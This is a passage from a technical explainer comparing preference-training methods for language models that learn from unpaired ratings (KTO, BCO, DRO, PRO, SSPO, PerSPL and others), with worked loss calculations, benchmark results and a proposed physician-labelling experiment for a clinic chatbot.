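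The quantity in brackets is the error. Training raises the response's log-ratio when the error is positive and lowers it when the error is negative. For answer A in the ibuprofen example, the reward is 1 and the implicit reward is 0.4. If people would like 90% of the reference model's answers, the correct baseline is 0.99 and the error is 1 − 0.99 − 0.4 = −0.39, so a thumbs up makes A less likely. If they would like only 1%, the correct baseline is 0.54 and the error is 0.06, so the same thumbs up makes A more likely.

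Richemond and colleagues prove that training needs no constraint linking the two networks, even though the correct baseline and the optimal policy depend on each other. The loss is zero only if the error is zero for every response, in which case the policy gives each response the probability π₀ · exp((r − V) / β). These probabilities must add up to one, which happens only if V equals β log Z(x).

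Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 1. The correct baseline V is then 0.62, and the policy gives the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%. If V were 0.5 instead, the loss could reach zero only if the probabilities were 82% and 30%, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100%. Some error therefore remains until V reaches 0.62.

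The proof assumes that the data covers every response the reference model might give. A clinic's log with one answer per question falls far short of this. If V(x) copied the one recorded reward for each question, the loss would be zero and the policy would never move away from the reference model. The developer has to rely on V giving similar values to similar questions instead of fitting each recorded reward separately. Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, where several scored responses can share a prompt, which makes it harder for V to copy every reward.

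They also work out how much damage a wrong baseline does. Suppose V stays fixed while the policy trains. Let μ(y | x) be the frequency of a response in the data, and let V̂(x) be the baseline that best fits the trained policy, which is the average of r − βρ over the data's responses to x. Then

|log [π(y | x) / π⋆(y | x)]| ≤ (2/β) · max |(V̂(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π(y | x) / μ(y | x))|

where the maximum is over all responses to the prompt. If V is off by 0.1, β is 0.1, and the policy gives no response more than twice as often as it occurs in the data, the probability of an answer can be wrong by a factor of up to 7.4. With β = 1, the factor is at most 1.2. A weak penalty for leaving the reference model thus makes an accurate baseline more important.

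The right-hand side is zero when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns from responses it generates itself, so a wrong baseline adds noise but no systematic error. Logged ratings are for responses from an earlier version of the model, so a wrong baseline biases the policy's updates.

DRO requires training a second network, V, alongside the policy. Richemond and colleagues tried using one network for both, but it performed worse. They also tried removing V. For a given policy, the best baseline is the average of r − βρ over the responses to a prompt, and substituting that average turns the loss into a variance. One response is not enough to estimate a variance. With two scored responses to the same prompt, the baseline cancels as it does in DPO, and the loss compares the difference in reward with the difference in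 implicit reward. To use single responses, the team computed the variance across a batch of different prompts. That version improved on the starting model but did less well than DRO with a learned baseline.

### When one baseline for all prompts does harm

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in a batch. A small calculation with the DRO loss shows how such an assumption can affect the trained policy. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has two possible answers to a question about opening hours, scored 5 and 4, and two to a question about drug interactions, scored 2 and 1. For each question, the two answers are equally likely under the reference model and equally common in the data, and β is 1. The last two columns show how often the trained policy gives the better answer.

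| Question | Scores | Correct baseline | With its own baseline | With a shared baseline of 3.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 5 and 4 | 4.62 | 73% | 60% |
| Drug interactions | 2 and 1 | 1.62 | 73% | 93% |

The better answer scores one point higher on both the easy and the hard question, so the policy should favour it equally in both cases. The shared baseline is too low for the easy question, so training raises the probability of both answers, which weakens the preference for the better one. The baseline is too high for the hard question, so the policy almost stops producing the weaker answer, even though it scores only one point lower.

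This error affects KTO less, because KTO's baseline affects only the strength of an update. The correct KTO baselines in the earlier example were 0.1 and 4.6. Using 2.35 for both would change the strength of the update on answer A by about 3% or less.

Sharing a baseline becomes much more harmful when a developer uses it to convert scores into thumbs up or down. Richemond and colleagues did this to compare KTO with DRO, counting a response as desirable if its score was above the average of its batch. If the four answers in the table formed a batch, the average would be 3. Both answers about opening hours would count as desirable and both about drug interactions as undesirable, so KTO would learn nothing about which answer to either question was better. Some of DRO's advantage may therefore come from the conversion. DRO's own results are fairer evidence that separate baselines help. It beat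 the starting model 76.6% of the time with them and 72.1% of the time with one value per batch.

### One loss for pairs, thumbs and scores

A clinic may have some physician comparisons, some audit scores and a large log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *ULMA* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023) was an early step towards using them together. It replaces the Bradley–Terry model with the simpler assumption that a response with reward r gets a good label with probability σ(r), then expresses the reward through the policy, as DPO does. The exact reward is βρ + β log Z(x), and dropping the last term gives BCO's cross-entropy loss without the reward shift.

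ULMA imitates good responses directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, and applies a KL penalty only to bad ones, whose labels may be noisy. This suits a dataset in which experts wrote the good answers. It is riskier with patients' ratings, because the policy would imitate whatever patients liked with no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, reach a common loss by taking DPO apart. They show that if judges had compared all the responses to a prompt, the DPO loss would have the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

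−β · average of s(y) · log π(y | x)

½ · average over pairs of KL(fair coin ‖ coin with heads probability σ(a − b))

Here a and b are the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. The score s(y) is the chance that a judge prefers y to a randomly drawn response, minus ½, so a response that beats 80% of the alternatives scores 0.3. The second term is zero when all the implicit rewards are equal and grows as they spread out, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

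The first term uses people's judgements, but it handles one response at a time, so the score can come from comparisons, thumbs up or down (+½ or −½), or numerical ratings minus their average. The second term uses no judgements, so it can include responses that nobody has rated.

Guo and colleagues use that freedom to prevent likelihood displacement, which DPO permits because both terms cover only the two labelled responses. The new method, PRO, adds a "hyper response" that stands for everything else the policy could say. Its probability is one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, so it costs almost nothing to compute. And since any particular long answer is very unlikely, the hyper response has a probability close to one under both models and an implicit reward close to zero. Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero. For a preferred response with implicit reward a and a rejected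 one with b, the loss is then

−log σ(a − b) + g(a) + g(b), where g(z) = −½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z)

In the ibuprofen example, a is 0.4 and b is −0.2, and the PRO loss is 1.849. If both log-ratios fall by 5, the DPO loss stays at 0.437 but the PRO loss rises to 1.885. The increase is small, but it means that training to reduce the PRO loss pushes against the fall.

For a single rated response with implicit reward a, the loss is, apart from a constant,

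−s · a + α · g(a)

The constant α sets the strength of the second term. Training balances when α · (σ(a) − ½) = s. With α = 2.5, Guo and colleagues' usual setting for single ratings, the target for the implicit reward is 0.85 after a thumbs up and −0.85 after a thumbs down. If 55% of patients like an answer, the ratings average s = 0.05 and the target is only 0.08. PRO therefore distinguishes a narrow majority from near-unanimity, as BCO does and KTO does not. For unanimous ratings, a balance exists only if α is above 1.

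When each prompt has only one rating, the method again lacks a baseline for each prompt. Guo and colleagues' theory requires the scores for a prompt to average zero. If a prompt has several numerical scores, subtracting their mean achieves this and gives the prompt its own baseline. A single rating minus its own mean is always zero, which would give the policy no training signal, so the version for thumbs up or down uses fixed values of +½ and −½. The target of 0.85 is then the same for every prompt. If answer A has an implicit reward of 0.4, a thumbs up raises that reward whether people would like 90% of the reference model's answers or 1%. PRO puts the three kinds of feedback into one formula, but it learns less from single ratings than from several scores for the same prompt.

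Setting the hyper response's reward to zero is also less accurate for short answers. If the policy answers "Yes" half the time, the hyper response, which covers all other answers, has a probability of only one half, and its implicit reward may be far from zero.

### Pseudo-labels from a few pairs

In Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), Lee and colleagues combine a few preference pairs with unlabelled text. They used 611 preference pairs with 20,786 unlabelled responses in one experiment, and 1,093 pairs of medical answers with 20,479 unlabelled ones in another.

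SSPO scores a response by the average log-probability that the policy gives its tokens (the word fragments that models process), multiplied by a constant β. No reference model is involved. On the pairs, training raises the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one, much as in DPO but with a required margin. The method then looks at how the scores of preferred and rejected responses are distributed. It estimates each distribution by placing a small bell curve on every observed score and adding the curves together, and it searches for the threshold δ with the least expected error:

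expected error = P(good) · share of preferred responses below δ + P(bad) · share of rejected responses above δ

P(good) is the developer's guess at the share of good responses in the unlabelled text. Lee and colleagues set this guess to one half. If scores for preferred and rejected responses follow bell curves with means of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best threshold is 0.5, which misclassifies 16% of each group.

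To train on the resulting pseudo-labels, SSPO compares each response with a hypothetical one whose score is δ. For a response with score r, the loss is −log σ(r − δ) if the label is good and −log σ(δ − r) if it is bad. This is BCO's loss with the threshold δ as the baseline.

Early in training, the two distributions overlap heavily and the pseudo-labels are unreliable. SSPO therefore starts with all the weight on the pairs, then reduces it exponentially towards a floor equal to the pairs' share of the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses, the floor is 2.9%. The threshold and the labels keep changing as the policy learns.

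Even so, the policy is learning from labels it produced itself, so mistakes can reinforce themselves. The push on a response pseudo-labelled good is proportional to σ(δ − r), which is largest at the threshold, where the label is least certain. Lee and colleagues say responses far above the threshold get a strong push, but their formula gives them the weakest. They add that if the labels were nearly random, the upward and downward pushes would partly cancel.

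Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem, but its assumption is very strong. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every preferred response in the pairs scores above some threshold and every rejected response scores below it. With 611 pairs and equal spreads, a 95% guarantee requires the average scores of the two groups to be about nine standard deviations apart, compared with two in the bell-curve example above. With 6,113 pairs, the requirement rises to about ten, because the theorem allows no exceptions and more pairs offer more chances for one.

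Real preferences are unlikely to separate so cleanly, since Bansal and colleagues found that a rejected response sometimes beats the preferred response to another prompt. Lee and colleagues call the theorem a conceptual foundation, and the threshold they use in practice minimises errors without assuming that there are none. But without clean separation, the theorem gives no guarantee about how many labels are right. It also covers only the responses in the pairs, not the unlabelled ones.

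If physicians wrote all the unlabelled answers, most are presumably good, but the threshold will still mark some as bad. The score partly reflects how predictable the wording is, so an accurate answer that names a rare drug may fall below the threshold, and training would then make the model less likely to produce it. A physician could check a sample of the answers marked bad before the developer trains on them.

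Some of SSPO's benefit may also come from imitation. To show how the unlabelled text helps, Lee and colleagues describe a question about sewing a button on a shirt. The unlabelled data contained a step-by-step guide to the same task, and the trained model's answer followed a similar structure. A model can learn that structure from a good example without learning anything about people's preferences.

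### Do scores for different prompts share a scale?

A single threshold makes sense only if a score means the same thing for every prompt. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that training on pairs does not ensure this, because adding the same number to both scores in a pair leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

In their example, a reward model gives the two answers to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and the two answers to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy on the usual test is 100%. But the preferred answer to the second prompt scores 99 points below the rejected answer to the first. With a threshold of 50, the model would label both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad.

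SSPO also has the missing baseline problem. It takes its threshold from the pairs, but the baseline cancels within each pair, so the pairs cannot determine the level of the scores.

SSPO's scores are more constrained than those of a separate reward model, because probabilities must add up to one and the policy can't raise the probability of every answer to a prompt. It can still raise or lower both answers in a pair by taking probability from other answers or giving it to them. Some prompts also have more predictable answers than others. With β = 10, which SSPO uses, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 80% scores −2.2, and one whose tokens have a typical probability of 50% scores −6.9. Suppose the better and worse answers about opening hours score −2.2 and −3, and those about drug interactions score −6 and −6.9. Any single threshold mislabels at least one of the four, and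 a threshold halfway between the two topics mislabels two. SSPO normalises the scores, but it subtracts the same running average from all of them, so the differences between prompts remain.

PerSPL is a method for training a reward model that predicts what a particular user will prefer. It adds a penalty to the pairwise loss:

average of [(r⁺ + r⁻) / 2]²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. In the example, both pairs move towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which a threshold of zero separates perfectly. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss for comparing answers to different prompts exceeds the ordinary pairwise loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the midpoints, so bringing the midpoints together limits the harm.

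PerSPL then uses each user's labelled pairs to fit a curve that converts a score into the probability that the user would have chosen the response. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. An unlabelled response gets a pseudo-label only if this probability is above a cutoff, such as 80%, or below the matching lower cutoff, in this case 20%. This avoids SSPO's heavy reliance on borderline cases. Because the curve differs between users, the same response can be labelled good for one user and bad for another. PerSPL then retrains the reward model from scratch on the pairs and the pseudo-labels, and repeats the cycle.

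The team's experiments show that the common scale matters. On two datasets, each in two settings, adding unlabelled responses without the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points for users in the training data. With the penalty, the same responses raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty alone changed almost nothing, as expected if it works by making the pseudo-labels usable. For new users, the unlabelled responses raised accuracy by 0 to 0.6 points.

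The evidence that the labels themselves improved is mixed. Among the most confident tenth of pseudo-labels, precision rose by 2.2 points on one dataset and fell by 1.2 points on the other, which is within the margin of error of 3.7. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with SSPO, because SSPO learns one set of preferences for everybody, so nobody has shown how much their penalty would improve SSPO.

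PerSPL solves only part of the problem. It creates a common scale by treating the midpoint of every pair as equally good. If both answers about a drug interaction are dangerous, the less dangerous one scores near 0.5, as does a good answer about opening hours. A response pseudo-labelled "good" is therefore probably better than the usual alternative, but it may still be unsafe. Such labels are enough to rank answers to the same prompt, which is what the experiments measured, but not to decide which answers a clinic's chatbot should learn to give. The penalty also applies only to prompts with labelled pairs, so scores for other prompts are comparable only as far as the model generalises.

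Paired data cannot show how good answers are in absolute terms, no matter how much of it a developer collects. The developer could learn this from a modest number of single judgements, for instance by asking a physician whether each of a few hundred answers is acceptable.

### Learning one person's preferences

Personal services have another reason to avoid pairs, because one client will rarely make enough comparisons to train a model. PerSPL still needs some comparisons from each new user, between 9 and 50 in its main experiments. C-BPO, the method in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, needs none. It takes texts such as headlines or product reviews, treats the person's own as likes and other people's as dislikes, and trains a small add-on module for that person without changing the main model.

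With BCO's loss alone, the model would learn to avoid everything the person shares with others, including correct grammar.

The correction, which subtracts the estimated contribution of the suitable texts, comes from positive-unlabelled learning. Suppose that when the model treats texts as dislikes, the average loss is 0.70 on other people's texts and 1.10 on the person's own, and that a share s = 0.3 of the other people's texts would suit her equally well. The suitable texts then account for about 0.3 × 1.10 = 0.33 of the 0.70. The unsuitable texts, which make up the other 0.7, account for the rest, so their average loss is (0.70 − 0.33) / 0.7, or about 0.53. During training, treating other people's texts as dislikes penalises shared qualities such as grammar, but the subtracted term offsets this by about the same amount, so the model learns mostly what distinguishes this person from everyone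 else.

A flexible model can memorise the person's few texts, which makes the subtracted loss very large and can turn the result negative. C-BPO therefore has to replace negative results with zero. Its derivation assumes that the suitable texts by other people resemble the person's own. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* acknowledges that the two collections share no texts, but argues that the assumption can still hold for the features they have in common.

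The method's binary labels come from who wrote each text, so nobody has to rate the texts. This suits a personal assistant that drafts emails in its client's voice. It suits counselling or coaching less well, because a client's messages show how she writes but not which replies help her.

A counselling service could instead use the replies that a client liked as positive examples and the replies that other clients liked as the mixture. The positive examples would be real feedback from one user, but the correction would be sensitive to small errors. Much good advice suits many people, so s would be high, and the formula divides by 1 − s. At s = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the subtraction becomes an error of 0.1 in the loss. The service would also need a legal basis for training each client's module on other clients' private conversations.

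## Benchmark comparisons of paired and unpaired training

The derivations show what information a single rating lacks, but not how much the missing information matters in practice. Researchers have tested this by training copies of the same model on paired and unpaired feedback and comparing the results. The first such experiments date from 2024 and used open models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores.

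### KTO against DPO in 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three public preference datasets. DPO learned from the pairs, and KTO from the same responses, unpaired. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning.

KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size when supervised fine-tuning came first, as it usually does. Its clearest wins came without that stage, when it beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but not on the four Pythia models. Without supervised fine-tuning, the DPO models produced rambling answers and whole made-up conversations, while the KTO models' answers stayed at about their original length. KTO could therefore help a developer who has ratings but no expert-written examples.

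The differences were larger when the team trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored other models' answers. In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval programming, and TydiQA question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
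|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both responses | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 10 points higher even when trained on only one response from each pair. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the team used 200 questions rather than the full 1,319. Each score would then have a margin of error of about 7 points. The gap between KTO and DPO is probably real, but the 3.5 points between the two versions of KTO and the four points KTO lost when the team removed its baseline could easily be due to chance.

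The last row shows a version of KTO that still learns from single responses, but its loss has the logarithmic shape of BCO's, so the examples that the policy gets most wrong now influence training. Its scores are within 2.5 points of DPO's on every benchmark. Most of KTO's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from the shape of its loss, not from the use of single responses. The closeness to DPO's scores also suggests that splitting the pairs did little to reduce performance.

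The team also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's answers beat the example answers 60.0% of the time, and the KTO model's answers beat them 65.2% of the time. When KTO used one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, its answers won 63.1% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so KTO with one response matched DPO but did not clearly beat it.

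Human judges saw a larger difference: on 214 prompts, they preferred the KTO model's answer to the example answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. The evaluation left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as programming, so it gives little indication of how either method would do on medical questions.

In another test, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses before training Llama-7B with KTO, and gave the remaining ones more weight to compensate. The model did at least as well as one trained with DPO on all the pairs. This shows that KTO doesn't need a desirable response for each undesirable one. But the test was easy to pass, because the researchers had found that none of their methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. KTO also kept every undesirable response, so it had 55% of the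 original data even after the largest cut.

### A contrary result on Anthropic-HH

Jung and colleagues got a much worse result for KTO on Anthropic-HH, the crowdworker comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They trained models with 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, and KTO raised the win rate above the fine-tuned starting model's by only about half as much as DPO did.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, may be part of the reason. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 0.000005 for KTO, compared with the usual 0.0000005 for DPO. Jung and colleagues used 0.000001 for every method, twice DPO's usual rate but a fifth of the one recommended for KTO. But a low rate cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the experiments in the KTO paper used DPO's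 default rate for all methods, and KTO still did well.

KTO's baseline may also have contributed to its shortfall against DPO. Jung and colleagues had already fine-tuned the models on the preferred responses, after which KTO's estimated baseline tends towards zero. Cross-entropy with a baseline of zero also did worse than DPO. Adding BCO's reward shift greatly improved cross-entropy at the same learning rate, and it then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. Repeating the experiment with KTO's recommended learning rate would show how much of the shortfall comes from the baseline.

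Lee and colleagues compared DPO and KTO more fairly by trying a range of learning rates for each. Both methods were baselines for their own method, SSPO. On UltraFeedback, the learning rate they settled on for KTO was 5 to 10 times the rate for DPO. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates after training on small parts of UltraFeedback, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model and data | DPO | KTO |
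|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 611 pairs | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 6,113 pairs | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, 611 pairs | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, 6,113 pairs | 13.0 | 16.7 |

KTO outperformed DPO in three of the four comparisons. It also led by 0.5 to 0.7 points in all four comparisons on a set of business questions, where its learning rate ranged from a fifth of DPO's to twice DPO's. These results suggest that well-tuned KTO performs at least about as well as DPO when both learn from the same pairs.

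Hyperparameters can matter more than the choice of method. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues, halving the weight on desirable responses cut KTO's BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5, below DPO's 44.1. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut KTO's GSM8K score from 53.5 to 45.0. A researcher can therefore make either method look better by tuning it and leaving the other at its default settings.

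### Scores against binary labels

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge on 5,000 test prompts, DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. Against the models' original answers, DRO won 78.9% and 81.5% of the time, and KTO won 67.5% and 78.2%. KTO therefore trailed DRO by 11.4 points with the smaller model and 3.3 with the larger one.

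Richemond and colleagues reduced the scores to binary labels for KTO, so it received less information than DRO. They tried three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DRO did best with the middle strength and KTO with the strongest, so KTO might have done better with an even stronger penalty. The experiment included no paired method, so it can't show whether scores are a good substitute for preference pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was limited in scale and number of tasks.

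### When praise and complaints come from different tasks

In most of these experiments, each prompt had both a liked and a disliked response. Jung and colleagues varied the share of prompts with both, taking likes from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and dislikes from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. When the share was a quarter, training with either KTO or BCO without reweighting made the 1.6-billion-parameter model worse at the FLAN tasks. BCO with reweighting still improved it.

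A clinic whose complaints mostly concern drug interactions runs the same risk, even if every complaint is justified.

The team also simulated a chatbot's log more directly by converting the helpfulness scores of a single model's answers in UltraFeedback into thumbs up and thumbs down. It did this separately for three models and trained two models on each set of answers. Reweighting helped in all six cases. KTO failed to improve the smaller model in two of three cases, although the low learning rate may again have been the reason.

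The gains from reweighting were modest. When the smaller model learned from rated answers from GPT-3.5, its win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the reward shift, 14.8% with reweighting and 16.2% with both. Jung and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

Unequal numbers of likes and dislikes may do less harm than unequal topics. Guo and colleagues report that PRO, their method for learning from several kinds of feedback, did about as well with 100 undesired responses for every desired one as with equal numbers. They also found PRO comparable to or better than DPO and several methods designed for one type of feedback.

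### KTO for diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, so they can calculate the probability of a response exactly. Diffusion language models start with a masked response and fill in many tokens in parallel over several steps, which makes the exact probability impractical to compute. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact log-probability in the KTO loss with an estimate of its evidence lower bound (ELBO). The paper tests this method, ELBO-KTO, on LLaDA-8B.

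GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the ELBO-KTO model's answers to the original model's 65.9% of the time on a mixed dataset made for KTO and 62.3% of the time on UltraFeedback. With a newer OpenAI model as judge, the rates were 63.8% and 62.2%. LLaDA-1.5, a version of the same original model trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, won 57.2% and 60.3% of the time. But that comparison favours ELBO-KTO, because only ELBO-KTO was trained on data from the same datasets as the test prompts. Jindal and colleagues did not train a paired method on the same data, so the experiment shows that KTO works on diffusion models but not how it compares with DPO.

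ELBO-KTO uses the average log-ratio of the correctly matched responses in each batch as its baseline. Removing the baseline lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points in all three settings tested. This is better evidence than the earlier KTO experiment that a baseline matters, although ELBO-KTO still uses the same baseline for every prompt in a batch.

The team also discarded part of one class of responses and adjusted the weights to compensate. Removing desirable responses hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones. This can be reconciled with the earlier experiment, in which KTO did well without 90% of its desirable responses, because that experiment tested only whether KTO still matched DPO, not how much performance it lost. For a service that collects mostly complaints, weighting alone may not make up for the missing praise.

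The effect on mathematics was much smaller than in 2024. LLaDA-8B already scored 79.5 on GSM8K, and ELBO-KTO raised this to 82.8. Scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

### How much unlabelled text adds

Lee and colleagues used SSPO to train Mistral-7B on 611 preference pairs, 1% of UltraFeedback, and 20,786 unlabelled responses from UltraChat, a collection of model-written conversations. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.7%. The best rival method reached 19.1% with ten times as many pairs.

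The main comparison gave most competing methods no extra text. An experiment in the paper's appendix addresses this by combining ordinary DPO on the pairs with imitation training on the same UltraChat responses, treating all of them as good.

| Training of Mistral-7B | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs alone | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| DPO, plus imitation of the unlabelled text | 26.5 | 29.5 |
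| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

With 611 pairs, SSPO beat DPO by 9.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, and imitation accounts for 9.5 of those points. Sorting the unlabelled responses into good and bad added the other 0.2 points, or 0.5 with 6,113 pairs. Without the length correction, SSPO led DPO with imitation by 1.1 to 1.2 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so differences this small could be chance. A developer with a stock of good expert answers therefore has reason to try simple imitation first.

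The headline result also depends on the model. With 611 pairs, SSPO brought Llama-3-8B to about 15%, below the 16.7% that KTO reached with 6,113 pairs. When both methods used the same number of pairs, SSPO was slightly ahead of KTO with 611 and 4 points ahead with 6,113.

More pairs still helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. Using all 61,135 pairs instead of 611 raised SSPO's win rate on Mistral-7B from 26.7% to 32.4%. At $18 a pair, based on ClinAlign's working time valued at US physicians' pay, 611 pairs would cost about $11,000 and the full set about $1.1 million.

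Lee and colleagues also tested SSPO on a toy task in which the shorter of two words was always preferred. When they swapped the labels on half of the pairs, SSPO chose correctly 76% of the time with ten pairs, compared with 57–59% for the other methods. With 100 pairs, SSPO's accuracy fell to 56%. Lee and colleagues take the ten-pair result as evidence of robustness to noise, but when half the labels are wrong, the pairs contain no information about which word is better, so the accuracy must come from something else, such as the unlabelled examples or a lucky draw of ten pairs.

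PerSPL's gains were smaller but more consistent. Xu and colleagues compared it with seven other reward models on four datasets, two of which contained real users' preferences. The table shows how often each model predicted which of two responses a user preferred. "New users" are people whose preferences the model had to learn from a few comparisons after the main training.

| Dataset | Best rival, known users | PerSPL, known users | Best rival, new users | PerSPL, new users |
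|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 94.6 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 70.7 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 examples per known user | 70.0 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 81.3 | 83.0 | 78.4 | 81.0 |

PerSPL scored highest in every comparison, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Only PerSPL received the unlabelled responses, so its lead reflects the combined benefit of the extra data and the method. The scores measure how well each method predicts preferences. Xu and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the reward model, so the results do not show whether users would notice a difference of a point or two.

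The binary labels in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* record only who wrote each text. A benchmark with such labels can measure how well a model imitates a person's writing, but not how well it learns from that person's ratings.

### The trouble with splitting pairs

Much of the "unpaired" data in these experiments, including much of what Ethayarajh et al. and Jindal et al. used, consists of preference pairs split in two. Splitting pairs lets researchers train DPO and KTO on exactly the same responses, but it makes the task easier than learning from real ratings.

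Splitting a pair gives each prompt one like and one dislike, so the two classes match in number and topic. The likes and dislikes in a real log may not match in either way, and the experiment with ShareGPT and FLAN shows that training can go badly when they don't.

The labels also carry information from the comparison, so they avoid the differences in strictness that affect real ratings. Using only one response per prompt, as in the GSM8K result of 50.0, removes the second response from the training data, but that response has still influenced the label. KTO therefore learned from single responses with labels as reliable as those from comparisons, and a clinic's log would not provide labels of this kind.

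Splitting preference pairs can also put KTO at a disadvantage, because it labels good responses as undesirable when they lost only to better ones. These experiments don't show whether the cleaner labels help more than the mislabelled responses hurt.

Jung et al. and Richemond et al. partly avoided the problem by using scores for individual responses. But the scores in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, a single rater with a fairly stable standard, whereas a clinic's ratings come from thousands of patients with different standards.

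GPT-4 models also judged many of the results, including those for models trained on UltraFeedback. A high win rate may therefore partly reflect training to match GPT-4's preferences. Jindal and colleagues used two judges, which agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.56 and 0.61), but OpenAI made both. In the OpenAssistant test, individual human judgements matched GPT-4's only 66–69% of the time. Benchmarks with known answers, such as GSM8K, avoid this problem, but they measure mathematical skill rather than whether an answer would help a patient.

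Equal numbers of labels also don't mean equal cost. When KTO learns from both halves of 1,000 pairs, it has 2,000 labelled responses, but these still require 1,000 comparisons, so it saves nothing on labelling. When it learns from one response per prompt, a developer collecting real ratings would need only 1,000 of them. That would halve the cost in the ibuprofen example, where a comparison takes 5 minutes and a single rating takes 2.5, so the same budget would buy ratings for 2,000 different prompts. The one-response experiments therefore understate what single ratings could achieve for the money, but they also overstate it because their labels come from comparisons and are more reliable than real single ratings would be.

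### An experiment with fixed expert hours

A direct test would give each format the same amount of expert time and let the number of labels vary. Suppose a developer has 200 physician hours for each of three groups, all working on questions like the ibuprofen one. With the times assumed earlier, the groups would produce:

| Task | Time per prompt | Prompts covered | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two answers | 5 minutes | 2,400 | 2,400 comparisons |
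| Rate one answer | 2.5 minutes | 4,800 | 4,800 ratings |
| Rate two answers shown together | 4.5 minutes | 2,667 | 5,333 ratings |

The developer would randomly assign physicians to groups, draw all the prompts from the same log, and have the same model write all the answers. The 200 hours should include training, breaks and near-ties, since these also take up the physicians' time.

The developer should next train copies of one model, using DPO on the comparisons and KTO and BCO on the ratings. The developer should also split the comparisons into single labels and train KTO and BCO on those. If KTO does well on the split comparisons but badly on the real ratings, the problem is the ratings. If it does badly on both, the problem is more likely KTO itself. One more copy should only imitate the answers that physicians liked, because imitation explained nearly all of SSPO's advantage. Each method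 needs the same number of trial runs to find its learning rate and other settings, and several repeats to show how much the results vary by chance.

Physicians who took no part in the labelling would then judge answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote them. They should compare the answers and also rate each one for safety, because *Peering Through Preferences* found that the evaluation format can determine which training method appears to win. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% for one model over another, the developer would need about 780 questions. At 5 minutes per question, the judging would take 65 hours and cost $13,000 at $200 an hour, on top of $120,000 for the labels.

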